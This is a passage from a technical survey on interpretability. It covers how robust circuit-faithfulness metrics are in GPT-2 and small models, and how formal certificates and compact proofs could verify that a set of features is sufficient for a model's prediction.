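Circuit scores, like sufficiency claims, depend on what is allowed to vary. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested a GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had found the circuit by hand and reported that it kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

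That figure came from setting the components outside the circuit to their average over prompts with three different names. When Miller and colleagues cut individual connections instead of whole components, the median rose well above 100%, so the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Other reasonable choices gave scores below zero. Even with the original method, scores varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

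They also studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of x's so far at each position. One connection carries only information about position. The circuit can omit this connection if ablation replaces its activation with one from another prompt, which leaves the information intact, but not if ablation replaces it with zero, which destroys the information. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. Each circuit is correct for its own set of allowed states, as with the two answers for the AND/OR network.

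### Several circuits pass the same test

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR and enumerated its circuits. They found 85 that gave the right answer on all the validation data with the rest of the network removed. On average, they found 535.8 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

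Some of this multiplicity is harmless, because the count covers every circuit that works and so can include the same circuit several times with different redundant parts. A list of subset-minimal circuits would be shorter. Méloux and colleagues also caution that these are toy networks and that language models may behave differently.

Language models seem to have the same problem, though. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a second IOI circuit while penalising overlap with the first. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96. Each selects the right name every time when all other connections are set to zero. The researchers also found 20 such circuits, and one with three connections, none of which is indispensable to the task.

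The overlap is still about twice what chance would give, since two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of the roughly 32,500 connections. The test is lenient, because a circuit only has to score one name above the other. A search over thousands of connections, with the rest set to zero, may also find a route that the intact model doesn't use. By their own figures, removing the first circuit leaves 93% of the second in place, yet accuracy drops to 46%, about the level of a coin toss. Either the 96 shared connections are vital, or the other connections interfere with the second circuit.

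In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, varying only how common the tokens in the prompts were. Circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but each worked about as well on the other's prompts. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the performance. The researchers also found that keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, as many studies do, can inflate a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

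Circuits don't always transfer well between variants of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tried each variant's circuit on the others, and the circuit remained faithful in fewer than half of the pairs. The choice of unit also matters. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components are much the same from prompt to prompt, but removing one task's circuit hurts an unrelated task about as much. Circuits made of neurons are specific to a task but vary between prompts.

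### What a certificate would add

Nobody seems to have certified a sufficient set of SAE or transcoder features in a language model, so the benefits described here are proposals. The closest demonstrated results are the certified circuits in small vision models and the three-connection circuit in an altered GPT-2-sized model.

The most direct benefit would be a guarantee that extends beyond the sampled prompts. For text, running every case can sometimes provide this. A template with two names and a list of 100 names gives 9,900 prompts, and a program could check them all. There are far more cases if the claim is that a circuit keeps its answer whichever three-name prompt supplies the replaced activations. Pairing each of the 9,900 prompts with each of the 970,200 three-name prompts gives 9.6 billion cases for one template. A verifier could cover them together by proving the claim over a region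 that contains all the activations. The region would have to suit text. The usual choice for images is a small ball around the input, but a small ball around a word's vector may contain no other word.

A certificate would also make it possible to list alternatives. Suppose two features $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 1 and both now at 1, give "Mary" a lead over "John" of

$$2a + 2b - 1.$$

Holding $a$ at 1 keeps the lead at 1 or more, so $\{a\}$ is sufficient, and so is $\{b\}$. A researcher who stops after finding $\{a\}$ might call it the mechanism. The hitting-set search that Canizales and colleagues use for concepts would find both sets, and with a complete verifier it could prove that there are no other minimal ones. This is practical for a few dozen units, but the number of minimal sets can grow exponentially with the number of units.

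The same search yields contrastive explanations, and here the only one is $\{a, b\}$. Erasing either feature alone leaves the answer unchanged, so changing the answer requires changing both. Contrastive sets could also include inactive features, which attribution graphs leave out by default. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that stay off when it recognises a name. An explanation of why the model answered has to mention that these features were off.

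Such sets could be used in editing a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. On balanced data, it got the profession right 61.9% of the time. After they removed the features that a person judged irrelevant to the task, accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. These figures are measured averages. A certificate could add that no allowed setting of the gender features changes an individual decision, which means that the remaining units are sufficient for it. Those units would include the error terms, which may also encode gender.

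### What it would leave open

A sufficient set lists features without ordering them. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case where a per-layer transcoder shows a chain of seven steps, all made of "Copenhagen" features, while a cross-layer transcoder merges them into features of the first layer. Both could support the same certificate about the next token, but if the model does strengthen "Copenhagen" step by step, only the per-layer graph shows that process.

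A proof also would not establish what a feature means. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, although many features seemed to fit the label "say 'during'". A certificate would apply to a feature's values, but the feature's label might fit only some of the inputs that produce those values.

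A certificate also wouldn't show which of two sufficient routes produced the answer. In the example, $a$ and $b$ contribute equally, and proving that either one alone is sufficient doesn't make it the cause. Circuits add a complication, because some components may become active only when others fail. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 that do little on an ordinary IOI prompt but take over when the main heads are disabled. A circuit with only the backups might pass a sufficiency test, although the main heads produced the original answer. Holding units at their present values excludes this case, because backups fixed at their inactive values don't guarantee the answer.

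### Using a mechanism to shorten a proof

Circuit analysis has also helped with certification. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head, no MLP and 8,320 parameters, and the models average 99.92% accuracy. They aimed to prove a lower bound on accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

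Running the model on every input gives the exact answer but is slow. To find a faster method, the researchers worked out what the models do. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Their "cubic" proof uses the fact that, in this architecture, a model that is right on certain related sequences with at most three distinct numbers must also be right on the original sequence. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. Faster proofs group together all the numbers well below the largest and assume their worst possible contribution. This is much like a sufficiency check in which the largest and last numbers are fixed units and the small ones are free.

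| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, terms bounded separately | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Simplified attention and direct path | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the leftover error | $2^{22}$ | under 0.001% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Bounding two terms separately lets a variable they share take a different value in each. This causes both the drop from 70.2% to 34.9% and the failure of interval arithmetic on the two-concept head. Gross and colleagues reduce the loss by moving the average of one term into the other before bounding them.

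They also found that the bounds were tighter for models that fitted the simplified description better, even at the same proof length. One can therefore use such a bound to grade an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) graded explanations this way for models that combine elements of a mathematical group. Its own explanation gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier explanations of the same task. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to a ReLU MLP that earlier analyses of modular addition had left unexplained.

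These bounds concern average accuracy on toy tasks, so they don't certify a reason for any single decision. The lesson for sufficient sets would be to choose bounds on the free units based on what those units do. No one has yet tried this on SAE features.

### Obstacles

Transformers are harder to verify than ordinary feed-forward networks because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and then applies softmax, which turns scores into proportions (*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, 2026). At the scale of large language models, according to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), existing guarantees cover filters around the model, statistics over prompts or logs of its actions, but not the worst case of the network's own computation.

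Current verifiers handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but the transformers in the compact proofs have only 8,320, and Pythia-70M has more than 8,000 times as many. Depth, as well as size, makes certification harder. Even in a one-layer model, when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix in the attention computation separately, the individual errors were small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless.

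One could avoid having to verify attention by certifying the local replacement model behind an attribution graph. With attention and normalisation frozen, its only non-linear steps are the feature thresholds, which verifiers handle well. But the proof would apply to the replacement, not the original model. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, these had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the mismatch grew considerably over further layers. Freezing attention also removes some of the most interesting computation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it.

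Plain deletion is impractical across all of Haiku's 30 million features. Trying each one once would take 43 years at 45 seconds per query, the limit that Hadad and colleagues set. A prompt of 20 tokens has about 4,700 active features, and trying only those would take up to 59 hours. If the allowed variation is a box, one could rank the active features by their influence in the attribution graph and use binary search, which needs about 13 queries. One would still have to decide how the inactive features may vary. Holding them all at zero makes the proof easier, but it excludes every case in which one of them switches on.

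The error terms need a rule too, and each option has a drawback. Setting them to zero gives the replacement model that matched only half of the next tokens. Letting them vary freely adds a vector of free units at every layer and position, and few sets of features are likely to remain sufficient under that much variation. Holding them at their present values is easiest, but an error vector may contain enough detail to identify the prompt, and then the guarantee is empty in the same way as one that fixes a single neuron's exact value. An explanation that holds the error terms fixed should list them among its units.

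Finally, each certificate covers one next token. For an answer of 200 tokens, a model makes 200 predictions, each based on the text so far. If it always picks the top-scoring token, one could chain the certificates, since the sets for the earlier tokens guarantee the text that later predictions depend on. But a free unit at an early position can affect every later prediction through attention, so the later proofs have to cover more variation. With tests on samples instead of proofs, the chance of a failure would grow with the length of the answer. If each step had an independent 99% chance of passing, all 200 would pass only 13% of the time. A guarantee of the exact wording is also stricter than most users need, because many wordings give the same answer. Certifying the answer itself would first require defining "the same answer" in a form that a verifier can check.
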